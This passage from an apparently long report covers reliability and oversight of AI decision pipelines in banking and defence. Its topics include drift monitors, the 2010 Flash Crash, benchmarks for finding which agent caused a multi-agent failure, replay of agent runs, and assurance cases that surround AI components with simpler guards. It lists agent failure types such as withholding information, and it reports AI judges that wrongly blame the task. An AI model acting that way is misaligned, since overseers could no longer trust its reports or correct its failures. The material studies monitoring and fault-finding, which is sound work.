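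Nobody appears to have published an independent test of this monitor in a deployed financial system, and there is little public evidence on how well other monitors work there. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes monitoring at two payment companies but gives no detection rates for either. Stripe looks for early signs of trouble in disputes and in the results of extra identity checks, which can take 120 days or more to arrive. Adyen runs "ghost" models that score live payments without affecting them and watches for disagreement with the main model.

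*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) measures false alarms from five common detectors over simulated 30-day periods, but on a public dataset about people's incomes. The paper notes that researchers usually test detectors on one artificial shift at a time, whereas a live system repeatedly checks many features. Lenders could run a more realistic test by applying the date mistake from the Equifax error to a copy of their old loan applications and counting the days until any of their monitors raised an alarm.

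### Crowding

A firm can control its own pipeline well and still suffer because its competitors depend on the same data or models. Aldridge and Krawciw illustrate this with two simulated trading agents. Each agent's return in a period is

μ + βF + √(1 − β²) ε.

F is a signal that both agents share, such as a news feed, and ε is random noise that differs between them. A larger β makes the agents more alike, and the correlation between their returns is β². The risk of a joint drawdown, meaning any period in which both agents lose money, rises from 39.2% in calm markets to 79.3% under stress.

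Aldridge and Krawciw chose these percentages as targets and solved for the values of μ and β that would produce them, so the percentages are not findings. They also made each agent more likely to lose on its own, which accounts for most of the increase.

| | Calm | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given agent loses | 60% | 85% |
| Correlation between the agents | 0.21 | 0.81 |
| Chance that both lose, if they were independent | 36.0% | 72.3% |
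| Chance that both lose, in the simulation | 39.2% | 79.3% |

Two unconnected agents with the same individual risks would already go from 36% to 72%. The shared signal adds about 3 percentage points in calm markets and 7 under stress. The model probably understates the danger of crowding in another way, because its agents cannot move prices. When many funds hold the same shares and one has to sell, the price falls and the others may have to sell too. Aldridge and Krawciw cite August 2007, when forced sales by one or more large quantitative funds spread losses to similar funds that had no formal connection to them.

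Their recent example is Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that bet heavily on AI infrastructure with borrowed money. In July 2026, many of the shares it held fell by 30% or more. The fund had to sell all its public shares at a discount, and its assets dropped from about $45 billion to $10 billion within weeks. People chose its positions, so its losses are evidence about crowded, indebted portfolios, not about AI models.

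The evidence for crowding in the news strategy is indirect. The strategy's five-year Sharpe ratio fell from a peak near 4.5 to between 2.1 and 2.5 after 2018, and Didisheim and colleagues attribute this to wider use of language models by investors. Their explanation is plausible, but smaller profits do not show that the firms would all lose money at the same time.

Crowding may be more serious in fraud detection, where banks pool their data and many use the same few vendors. A bad update could make many banks decline the same legitimate customers on the same day. In the Equifax error, one supplier's mistake reached many lenders at once. Aldridge and Krawciw propose that firms tell regulators which shared feeds, databases and vendors their systems rely on, and roughly how much weight each has in the decision. Regulators could then find shared dependencies that no single firm can see.

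### The Flash Crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes after trading programs reacted to one another. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points before ending the day down 348, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010). The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, investigated the crash together.

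Their report starts with a large investor that wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) to protect itself against falling prices. *Crash Cart*, a statement by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), values the contracts at more than $4 billion. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains that the investor used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Such a rule is sensible when high volume means there are plenty of buyers.

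That afternoon, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales and then began selling too. According to the regulators' report, quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, mostly by trading them back and forth with each other, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. The selling program could not distinguish this from real demand. Under its 9% rule, 27,000 contracts of volume called for another 2,430 sales, about twelve times as many contracts as the high-frequency traders had taken on.

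The fall then spread to ordinary shares because other traders bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares. CNNMoney (2010) reports that the plunge briefly erased $1 trillion in market value.

The selling program followed its rule, and a test of it in a normal market would have found nothing wrong. The harm came from how it interacted with other firms' programs, which makes this a composition failure across a whole market. People dispute how much of the crash this explains. Chilton stressed that there was "no one culprit", since worrying economic news from Europe had already made markets nervous. Euromoney's *Securities trading* reports that some in the industry doubted the official account, including the importance it gave to the contracts that high-frequency traders passed around. Whichever account is right, the investor could have protected itself and others by setting a minimum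 price, so that its program stopped adding to the fall whatever the other programs did.

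## Experiments on finding which component failed

After a decision pipeline fails, its owners need to know which component to repair. Knight's technicians guessed wrong and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether language models can diagnose failures by teams of AI agents, a task called fault attribution or failure attribution. The model gets the full log of a failed run and has to name the agent and the step that caused the failure. Agents are convenient to study because they pass most of their work to one another as text, so their logs record far more than a bank's or an army's usually would.

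### The decisive error in a loan log

Researchers usually define the cause of a failure counterfactually, by what would have happened if something had been different. The decisive error is the earliest mistaken step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

Suppose five agents assess a bakery's loan application. The bank lends if yearly debt repayments, including those on the new loan, are at most 40% of yearly income. The bakery earns £60,000 a year and would repay £18,000, or 30%, so the bank should approve the loan.

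| Step | Agent | What the log shows | Decision if only this step changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents | Misspells the bakery's name | Decline |
| 2 | Documents | Reports income of £15,000 a quarter, correctly | No correction needed |
| 3 | Income | Records £15,000 as the yearly income | Approve |
| 4 | Debts | Reports repayments of £18,000 a year, correctly | No correction needed |
| 5 | Calculator | Divides 18,000 by 15,000 and reports 120% | No correction needed |
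| 6 | Decision | Declines the loan without questioning the 120% | Approve, if the agent asks and gets the right income |

The decisive error is step 3, because the definition requires the earliest step whose correction would have been enough to rescue the application. The decision agent could also have rescued it, but only later. The misspelling is the first visible mistake, but it does no harm because the later agents look up the bakery by its registration number. The 120% is the oddest entry, though the calculator divided correctly.

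That choice is a convention, and it favours causes near the start of the pipeline. At Minab, it would place the blame on the old database entry and not on the commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings.

The definition also doesn't work when either of two mistakes would have caused the failure on its own. If the debts agent had reported £30,000 instead of £18,000, correcting the income alone would give a ratio of 50%, and correcting the debts alone would give 120%. The bank would decline the loan either way, so neither mistake would count as decisive.

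### Two studies from 2025

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the task of finding the agent and step responsible for a failure, and a benchmark for it, Who&When. The benchmark contains 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems of agents, some designed by an algorithm and some by hand. People labelled each log with the responsible agent and the decisive step.

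Language models then read the logs in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads one step at a time and stops at the step it labels as the decisive error. In binary search, it repeatedly predicts which half of the remaining log contains the error. For a log of 130 steps, the step-by-step method can take 130 queries, while binary search takes at most eight.

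The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible for the failure and 14.2% for identifying the step. Reading the whole log at once worked better for finding the agent, while reading it step by step worked better for finding the step. Accuracy also varied with the type of log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) cites step accuracies of 25.5% for one part of the benchmark and 8.8% for the other, which covers hand-designed systems.

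*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the mistakes agents make. Six experts studied 150 logs and identified 14 types of failure in three groups.

| Group | Failure types |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Coordination | Restarting the conversation; failing to ask for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent; acting against one's own reasoning |
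| Checking | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

To test the list, annotators labelled 15 logs independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two people agree on 94% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88. A language model that labelled logs with the same list had a kappa of 0.77 with the experts. The final dataset has 1,642 labelled logs.

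Fifteen logs is a small sample, and agreement on the type of mistake does not establish that the mistake caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite the study's own remark that checking failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". The list is also incomplete. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compared it with failures that developers had reported on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and 63% of those failures belonged to types with no counterpart among the list's 14.

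### Results with 2026 models

Newer models have improved less than one might expect at finding the step that caused a failure from the log alone. *CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models released in 2026 on the logs in Who&When. The models found the right step in 3% to 12% of the logs from hand-designed systems and 11% to 22% of the other logs.

Methods that split the task into stages do much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model first work out which steps used information from which earlier steps. The model then picks out suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and where they went, and chooses the decisive step. In one log, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12. At step 16, another agent compared two rankings and overlooked *Demon Slayer*, although the table included it. The final answer, at step 19, listed five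 shared films instead of six. Tracing the links from step 12 to 16 to 19 shows that the retrieval was sound and the error began at step 16.

These links account for much of the improvement. When Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps but removed the links between them, step accuracy on Who&When fell from 52.7% to 40.2%.

The table compares this method with all-at-once reading by the same model, GLM-5.2. The second benchmark, *Who&When Pro*, contains 12,326 failed runs, and Deng and colleagues used text logs from 300 of them. To create each failed run, the benchmark's makers replayed a successful run up to some point, injected one error and let the run continue. They kept only the runs that failed as a result, according to *ReCast* (2026).

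| Logs | Method | Right agent | Right step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original benchmark | All at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| Original benchmark | Tracing links | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |
| Injected errors | All at once | 67.4% | 69.7% | 89.3% |
| Injected errors | Tracing links | 85.4% | 80.3% | 95.3% |

The advance looks smaller in the last column. On the original benchmark, an engineer who reads three steps on either side of the model's guess would find the error about 70% of the time with either method. Tracing links matters most if software will act on the answer without a person reading the log. But nearly half the exact answers are wrong, so such software could easily repeat the Knight technicians' mistake.

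Long logs are still a serious problem. On Who&When logs of 33 to 130 steps, the link-tracing method found the right step only 17.2% of the time. The higher scores on injected errors may be partly due to shorter logs, and an error planted in an otherwise successful run may also be easier to notice.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced another benchmark, TraceElephant, which supplies full execution records. The best accuracy that Su and colleagues report on it is 70.8% for identifying the agent at fault and 38.4% for identifying the step, each from a different method. Neither their study nor Deng and colleagues' tested the most capable models now available, which may do better.

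### Failures without a decisive step

A method can score high without understanding the log. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that handle airline and retail customers, and found that a rule that always names the last step as the point of failure was right 67% to 96% of the time. This is because many agents failed by giving up, and by convention such failures are labeled at the point where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end.

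They then used replay to look for an action that had made the customer's goal unreachable. Only 66 of 596 failures (11%) contained one, and on these the last-step rule did little better than chance. In the other 530, the agent could still have completed the task.

Omissions were important in the earlier cases too. Nobody copied Knight's update to the eighth server, loaded the Mode 1 codes into the Patriot battery or corrected the Minab database entry. A log of actions doesn't show these omissions. To find them, investigators need to compare the log with a list of what should have happened, such as a deployment checklist.

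Trained annotators don't always agree on which step to blame for a failure. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three of them looked for the earliest point in each log where someone could have intervened. All three chose the same point in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. Because experts can disagree, *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) collects several experts' views of each log, so that a method can get credit for any reasonable answer. A bank deciding which vendor pays for a failure would still have to choose one answer.

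### Correcting a step and running it again

The scores above mostly measure how well a model guesses what a correction would have done. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a claim about the cause needs an experiment in which engineers restore the run to the point where the suspected cause occurred, change only that cause and let the agents continue. Few researchers do this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had two language-model coders review 41 papers on agent failures. One coder found a single paper that restored a run midway and continued it with the same agent, and the other found three.

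The calculation itself is simple. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) defines a step's effect as the difference between the outcome of the original run and the outcome when that step is removed or replaced. Since agents act partly at random, engineers need to repeat both versions. In the loan example, suppose they correct step 3, run the rest 20 times and get 18 approvals. They also let the income agent redo step 3 without help in 20 runs and get 3 approvals. The correction has raised the approval rate by

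18/20 − 3/20 = 0.75.

If the unaided runs had produced 17 approvals, the original failure would have been mostly bad luck, and a single successful rerun after the correction would have been misleading.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) automates this kind of test. It reruns a step many times with the same model and measures how the outcomes change. It can also divide blame between two mistakes by using Shapley values, which average each correction's contribution over every possible order of corrections. In the version of the loan log with two mistakes, whichever correction comes first doesn't help and the second always does, so each mistake gets half the blame. The evidence for the method is limited because its developer validated it only on two artificial systems whose causes were known.

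Replay can also produce training data. *AgenTracer* (2025) used replay and injected errors to label more than 2,000 failed runs, then trained a small model on those runs to read logs without rerunning anything.

Rerunning a whole task takes a lot of computation, and later steps may change for reasons unrelated to the correction. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) therefore replays a single decision with altered information. This shows more clearly how the information affected that decision, but not whether the final result would have changed.

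### When a restored run is not the same run

An experiment by Pakhomov and Nijkamp shows how a replay can go wrong without anyone noticing. They ran a scripted agent, instead of a language model, in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. They saved the environment at 24 points, restored exact copies and compared what happened next with the original run.

Five copies of each saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The cause was the random number generator, which always produces the same sequence when started from a given number (the seed). The original run was partway through its sequence, while every copy started again from the beginning. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved the position in the sequence, all 24 cases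 matched.

Engineers who compared only the copies would have wrongly concluded that the replay was exact. Checking only the final result would have missed the error too, because the scripted agent retried failed tools and always reached the same result.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a related problem when they replayed 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for email, music and other everyday tasks. With the recorded settings, 42 replays passed all the checks. When they also reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 passed. Most of the difference came from harmless text, such as the expiry times of login tokens (the codes that prove a user has logged in). When they compared only the databases and test results, the gap shrank from 26 runs to 4.

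Two replays with the same printed output, database contents and test result could still behave differently afterwards. In one case, one replay had used 20 different login tokens and the other had used the same token throughout. Liu and Lu then logged the user out and tried to change a playlist with the first token. The change succeeded in the replay with 20 tokens, because the logout had cancelled a different token, and failed in the other. A replay may therefore be accurate enough to explain the original failure but not to test a repair.

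### What to log and what stays unrepeatable

Engineers can reconstruct a run only if the pipeline saved the necessary records as it ran. Most of these records are much harder to recover later.

| Record | What it should include | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The exact data each component received, and the databases as they stood at the time | The replay uses corrected data and the failure disappears |
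| Versions | Models, code, settings and tool descriptions | Engineers test a different system |
| Prompts | The full text sent to each model, including memory and earlier messages | A template looks fine although the text inserted into it was wrong |
| Tool results | Every reply, including errors and delays | An agent gets a different answer and takes another path |
| Randomness | Seeds and the position in each random sequence | A copy diverges from the original run |
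| Time and access | The clock, login tokens and permissions | Tokens expire or an action fails for a new reason |
| Human decisions | What the reviewer saw, chose and changed | The replay leaves out a component |

A log this complete contains customers' finances or secret intelligence, so it needs as much protection as the original data. Outsiders would also need some assurance that nobody had altered the log, which tamper-proof records can provide.

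Even a complete log may lack the replies needed to rerun the system after a correction. In the loan example, an income of £60,000 might lead the decision agent to request a credit report that was not requested in the original run. The log contains no reply to that request, so the engineers need a working copy of the credit database as it was on the day of the original run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp reran agents with a hosted model, 52 of 56 calls departed from the original sequence of requests.

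Models hosted by a vendor also make these experiments harder. Pakhomov and Nijkamp resent a few identical requests to a hosted model with the same seed, and none of the four comparable replies matched the originals. On a model they ran themselves, all 34 matched. The hosted test is very small, but it fits Khatchadourian and Franco's finding that some models give different answers even at the setting meant to remove randomness. If the vendor has retired the old version, the bank cannot run it. The bank can still replay the stored answers up to the suspect step and then compare many runs with and without the correction on a newer version, but the result would be evidence about a similar pipeline rather than the one that failed.

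Other people's reactions are even harder to reproduce. If Knight's router had stopped at the right number of shares, other traders would have seen different prices and placed different orders. A human reviewer who knows how a case ended can't judge it as if they didn't, though a bank can give the file to someone who doesn't know the outcome.

### Missing records and late outcomes

In a pipeline with several owners, nobody may have the complete log. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that belong to different owners and keep private records. Some of Cemri and colleagues' failure types, such as losing a shared conversation history, do not arise there, but other failures do, such as one agent delegating a task and then never using the result.

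A bank can still test a vendor's component from outside by replacing its output with a correct one. If the bank substitutes the right credit score and the decision changes from decline to approve, the error came from the credit bureau or its data. But as with the Equifax error, the bank cannot tell from outside whether the bureau's formula or its inputs were wrong.

Failures are also harder to notice without access to a model's internals. Naagarajan and Streif's best single detector compared the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before each action, with those from successful runs. Given one failed and one successful run, it ranked the failed one as more suspicious 79% of the time, compared with 64% when runs were ranked by log length. A firm that rents a model through a vendor's service generally cannot see the model's activations.

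Benchmark researchers start with runs they know failed, whereas a lender may wait months to learn that a customer has stopped paying. Even then, a default doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. If a bank lends to 1,000 customers who each have a 3% chance of default, about 30 will default even if every component works perfectly. Investigators should ask whether each step was right given the information available at the time. Misreading the bakery's income would count as a mistake on the day of the decision, whatever happened to the loan later.

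Similar confusion occurs in software tests, where the test itself may be wrong. *Verifying the Verifiers* examines whether an AI judge can tell a faulty agent from a faulty task. The best judge, which could run code and inspect the results, reached a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 between human annotators. Weaker models too often attributed failures to the task. A bank's automated investigator with the same bias would tend to attribute failures to something other than the bank's own pipeline.

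Nobody appears to have published a fault attribution benchmark built from the logs of a bank or an armed force. The closest financial evidence comes from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), in which teams of agents forecast markets. In one case, agents working in sequence gave a confident probability because the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. In another, agents that criticised each other's forecasts persuaded a minority to abandon the correct view. These are single cases, so they do not show how often such failures happen.

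Banks and armed forces could build their own tests as *Who&When Pro* did. A bank could run old, correctly decided applications through a copy of its pipeline and plant one error in each, such as a quarterly income recorded as a yearly one. It would keep the cases where the decision changed and test whether its investigators, or their software, could find the planted error. An army could do the same in an exercise by planting an outdated building record. Neither would have to wait months for the true outcome. Their scores would probably be too high, since the same model, reading logs all at once, found 70% of injected errors but only 18% of those in the original benchmark.

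## Assurance cases and independent guards

Before a bank or an army starts using a pipeline, it needs reasons to believe that serious failures will be rare. Engineers who build flight controls and nuclear shutdown systems set out such reasons in an assurance case, an argument that breaks a claim about a system into smaller claims and supports each with evidence.

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International examine how far this method works for systems that contain AI. Both specialise in the safety of critical systems. They conclude that nobody understands AI components well enough to rest such an argument on them, so designers should trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with guards, which are simpler components that check or block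 its output.

### How many tests are enough

In commercial aviation, a failure that would bring down an aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion hours of flight. Bloomfield and Rushby explain why no test programme can establish this. If a system has run for n hours without failing, and testers know nothing else about it, it has only about a 50% chance of running for another n hours without failing. Testers would therefore need about a billion hours without a failure, which would take 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

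Most bank pipelines can tolerate more frequent failures. Suppose that each decision fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n decisions in a row all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n successes, testers can rule out with 95% confidence any p that would have given such a clean run less than a 5% chance. The limit is

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

To show that a pipeline fails less than once in 100,000 decisions, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number rises to about 474,000. If engineers then repair the fault, the system has changed, and strictly speaking the count starts again.

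A large bank may process 300,000 payments in a few hours, though it can take weeks to learn which ones it judged wrongly. At the rate of the Iran campaign's first day, about 1,000 targets, armed forces would need 300 days of bombing to accumulate as many cases, and someone would have to find out what each target really was.

The trials also have to be representative. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that testers must draw them at random from real use, reproduce the real operating conditions and have a reliable way to tell success from failure. Testers must also assume that the future will resemble the past, and one changed component can immediately make that assumption false. *Software validation and artificial intelligence in finance* (Bakkar, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021), a primer in the Bank of England's staff paper series, describes an example from June 2012. A British bank reversed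 a software upgrade, but the upgraded software was incompatible with the previous version. About 6.5 million customers had trouble with payments, balances or online banking, and the disruption at one subsidiary continued until 10 July. The bank's experience with the previous version had not covered this combination.

Engineers of conventional critical systems need fewer tests because they first examine the design for faults. If this examination leaves them 95% confident that there are none, then according to Bloomfield and Rushby, n hours without a failure give good reason to expect another 10n without one. A regulator can approve an aircraft on this basis for its first year, when few are flying, and use that year's record to support approval for the next. Much of the confidence comes from the examination, since anyone 95% sure that a system has no faults is at least 95% sure that no fault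 will ever make it fail. Nobody can examine a learned model in this way, so its testers need to run more tests.

### Moving trust from the model to a guard

For conventional critical software, engineers must show that the specification meets the requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that any code the requirements did not call for is harmless. The last of these checks would have forced Knight to deal with Power Peg. None of them works for a learned model, because its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell from those numbers why the model does what it does. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore accept that the AI will sometimes fail and concentrate on keeping its failures from doing harm, an approach they call the dependability perspective.

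Their clearest example is a drone with an AI pilot that must stay inside a fixed block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check the drone's position, and an ordinary guidance system can take over at the boundary. Neither uses AI, so engineers can assure both by established methods, and the argument that the drone will stay inside the block does not depend on the AI pilot. Knight lacked limits on its total positions, which would have worked the same way.

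Other guards need a picture of the world that only AI can supply. A self-driving car's guard can apply sound rules about braking distances, but it also needs the locations of pedestrians. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona first detected a woman pushing a bicycle 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her. Its system kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, so it never correctly predicted her path. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that nobody can assure the accuracy of a picture built by machine learning. Ordinary databases can cause the same difficulty. Software that compares a target's coordinates with a list of protected sites is simple enough to assure, but its results are only as accurate as the list, as the outdated record of the Minab school showed.

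Guards also have drawbacks. A simple emergency brake acts late and abruptly, and if engineers make it more sensitive, it stops the car for no reason. Braking is also the wrong response to many hazards, such as a taxi blocking a fire engine.

### A small assurance case for blocking payments

Suppose a bank uses a vendor's model to block online payments that look fraudulent. Before a block takes effect, a guard sends a confirmation request to the customer's registered phone and releases the payment if the customer confirms it. The top claim is that over the next three months, for personal customers in Britain, the system will block no more than 1 legitimate payment in 100,000. (A system that blocked nothing would satisfy this, so a full case would need a second claim about fraud.)

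| Component | Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption about the rest of the pipeline | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | At least 98% of phone numbers are current | Audit of 5,000 accounts | Branch staff enter changes the same day | Some customers change numbers without telling the bank |
| Model | Flags at most 1 legitimate payment in 1,000 | Replay of 200,000 past payments | Live inputs are calculated as they were in the test | The vendor has since updated the model |
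| Guard | Releases at least 99 in 100 wrongly flagged payments | Trial with 2,000 customers | The request reaches the customer | The trial left out some kinds of customer |
| Release process | The tested versions are the ones in use | Version log | The vendor reports every change | The vendor makes an unannounced change |

The next step in the argument is to multiply the two error rates. If the model wrongly flags 1 payment in 1,000 and the guard misses 1 in 100 of those errors, the system wrongly blocks 1 payment in 100,000.

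The top claim can be false even if every team reports its evidence honestly. Suppose the bank recruited the 2,000 trial customers by text message, so all of them had a working number on file. The model treats a payment from an unfamiliar phone as suspicious. A customer who has changed phone and number without telling the bank is therefore more likely to have a payment flagged, and the guard sends the confirmation request to the old number. Only 2% of customers have outdated records, but they could easily account for a tenth of the wrongly flagged payments.

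The argument lacks a claim connecting the components, which is that the guard works on the payments the model gets wrong. Those payments differ from payments in general. The model's vendor and the guard's developers each had good evidence about their own component, but neither had a reason to check how the guard performs on the model's errors. The bank could collect that evidence by sampling wrongly flagged payments and checking whether the requests arrived. It could also change the design to let customers confirm with a card reader, which does not depend on the phone record.

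*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), also by Bloomfield and Rushby, begins with the question "What is the system?" They have found that many failures come from drawing the system's boundary too narrowly. In this case, the boundary included the phone records but left out the customers' habit of changing phones.

Writers of assurance cases call a doubt of this kind a defeater. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), if an investigation confirms a defeater that directly contradicts a claim, the claim is false, while a more general defeater leaves it unsupported. Learning how the bank recruited its trial customers would leave the guard's subclaim unsupported. Counting the system's actual mistakes could show that the top claim was false.

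### When one input defeats both the model and the guard

If the guard misses 1 in 100 of the model's errors regardless of their cause, the calculation is simple:

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose a tenth of the model's errors come from outdated phone records, which also make the guard fail every time. These errors have to be counted separately from the rest.

Errors with an outdated record: 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 10 in 100,000.

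All other errors: 1/1,000 × 9/10 × 1/100 = 0.9 in 100,000.

The total is 10.9 in 100,000, about eleven times the rate in the top claim. With a million legitimate payments a day, the bank would wrongly block about 109 instead of 10. The next table shows how the total depends on the share of errors with a common cause, and how much a better guard would help.

| Share of the model's errors that always defeat the guard | Wrong blocks per 100,000 if the guard misses 1 in 100 of the others | If it misses 1 in 1,000 of the others |
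|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| 50% | 50.5 | 50.1 |

Once a tenth of the errors have a common cause, making the guard ten times better at catching the rest barely changes the result. The bank would gain far more by correcting its phone records, or by adding a layer that does not use them. If a telephone helpline identified customers without those records and released half of the payments still wrongly blocked, wrong blocks would fall from 10.9 to about 5.5 per 100,000. Engineers call the use of several different layers of protection "defence in depth".

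Bloomfield and Rushby question the same kind of multiplication on a larger scale. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 times and their failures are independent, they would fail together only once in 100 million times. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combinations of different components are generally more reliable than single ones, but say there is no feasible way to validate independence. The payment example shows why this is difficult. To be 95% confident that outdated records and other common causes account for less than 1% of the model's errors, the bank would have to examine about 300 real errors and find no such cause in any of them. The model makes one error per 1,000 legitimate payments, so collecting 300 errors would take about 300,000 payments, as many as a direct test of the whole system.

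Separate development helps but doesn't guarantee independence. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) reports the views of engineers in several industries. One, in telecoms, wants AI-written code and the guardrails that check it to come from separate AI systems, and compares this to the old rule that developers should not test their own work. But two AI systems that learned from similar material or read the same database can make the same mistake. Some situations are also hard for any system. Few designers would have thought to test for the San Francisco crash that Bloomfield and Rushby mention, in which a car with a human driver threw a pedestrian under a self-driving taxi, and the taxi dragged the victim for several yards.

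### The case for trusting the model itself

Other researchers seek confidence in the AI component through careful training, fine-tuning, built-in guardrails and automated examination. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the trustworthiness perspective. It has some support here, because a better model reduces wrong blocks no matter how many of its errors share a cause with the guard's. If the payment model made one error in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000, and a tenth of its errors still defeated the guard, wrong blocks would fall from 10.9 to 1.1 per 100,000. The better guard in the table reduced them only to 10.1.

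For many tasks, nobody knows how to build a simple guard. A short program can check that a trade is under a limit, but not that a summary of an intelligence file is faithful. Where simple guards exist, they may interfere so often that users switch them off. Bloomfield and Rushby concede much of this. They describe a spectrum between the two perspectives, in which one AI component may guard another and itself be checked by a simpler guard, with conventional software as the last layer.

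Their later paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), takes a firmer line. It contrasts "safe AI" with "safe use of AI" and calls aligning opaque models an intractable problem. They want regulators to focus on the deployed system and require outside monitoring, separation between components and safe ways to fail. They also admit that when a language model does most of a system's work, checking it will probably require more AI, and they want these checkers to be "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor".

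This condition is hard to meet because a learned checker is as opaque as the model it checks, and showing that it is reliable takes the same long run of representative trials. The condition is easiest to meet when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. For example, an AI system might plan deliveries for 200 lorries, and ordinary software could confirm that no lorry is overloaded or in two places at once. Ordinary software cannot so easily confirm that a building is still a barracks.

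Looking inside the model could eventually give the trustworthiness perspective better evidence. *Position: Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) argues that regulators treat tests of behaviour as more conclusive than they are. It proposes adding a few narrow measurements of a model's internal workings and suggests that by 2028 developers could include the results of a 72-hour audit in their submissions under EU law. Bloomfield and Rushby noted in 2025 that researchers had linked some concepts to particular groups of artificial neurons, but thought this was still some way from the understanding assurance requires.

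### What formal verification can prove

A test covers one input at a time. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has some property for every input in a given range. Suppose part of a fraud model calculates

score = 400 + 100 × max(0, 2a + d − 3),

where a is the number of payments in the last hour and d is the distance from the last purchase in tens of kilometres. If a is between 0 and 2 and d is between 0 and 1.5, then 2a + d − 3 is between −3 and 2.5. The "max" turns negative values into zero, so the score is between 400 and 650. No payment in this range can reach a blocking threshold of 900, including combinations that no tester would have tried.

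Real neural networks contain thousands or millions of units like this one, and each unit's output can be either zero or positive. Fifty units allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, about a quadrillion. Verification software can avoid checking each combination by calculating ranges, as in the example. But the ranges tend to widen from one layer to the next, until they are too wide to prove anything useful.

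Much of the work on learned models tries to prove robustness, meaning that a small change to the input cannot change the output. Classifiers often lack it. Researchers have altered images in ways people cannot see and caused a model to give a completely different answer. In the June 2025 revision of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby write that robustness guarantees had so far scaled only to relatively simple systems, not to the object detector of a self-driving car. They regard proposals for AI with guaranteed safety as speculative.

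They also stress that accuracy matters more than robustness. A proof might show that slight changes to a satellite image never alter the label "barracks", but if the building is a school, the model will mislabel every version of the image.

A fraud model with a few dozen inputs is far smaller than a car's vision system, so a bank may be able to prove useful facts about it, such as that an increase in recent disputes never lowers the fraud score. A language model that summarises suspicious cases is far larger than either. At present, the guard is often the better subject for a proof. For example, the code that stops trading at a fixed limit can be short, and engineers can state exactly what it should do.

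### A framework for American defence

In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), Kapusta, Jin and colleagues propose assurance cases for AI across the US Defense Department. Most of the team work in the department's central AI office. Every system would have the same top claim, that within its defined scope it "will achieve its intended outcomes without introducing unacceptable risks" throughout its life.

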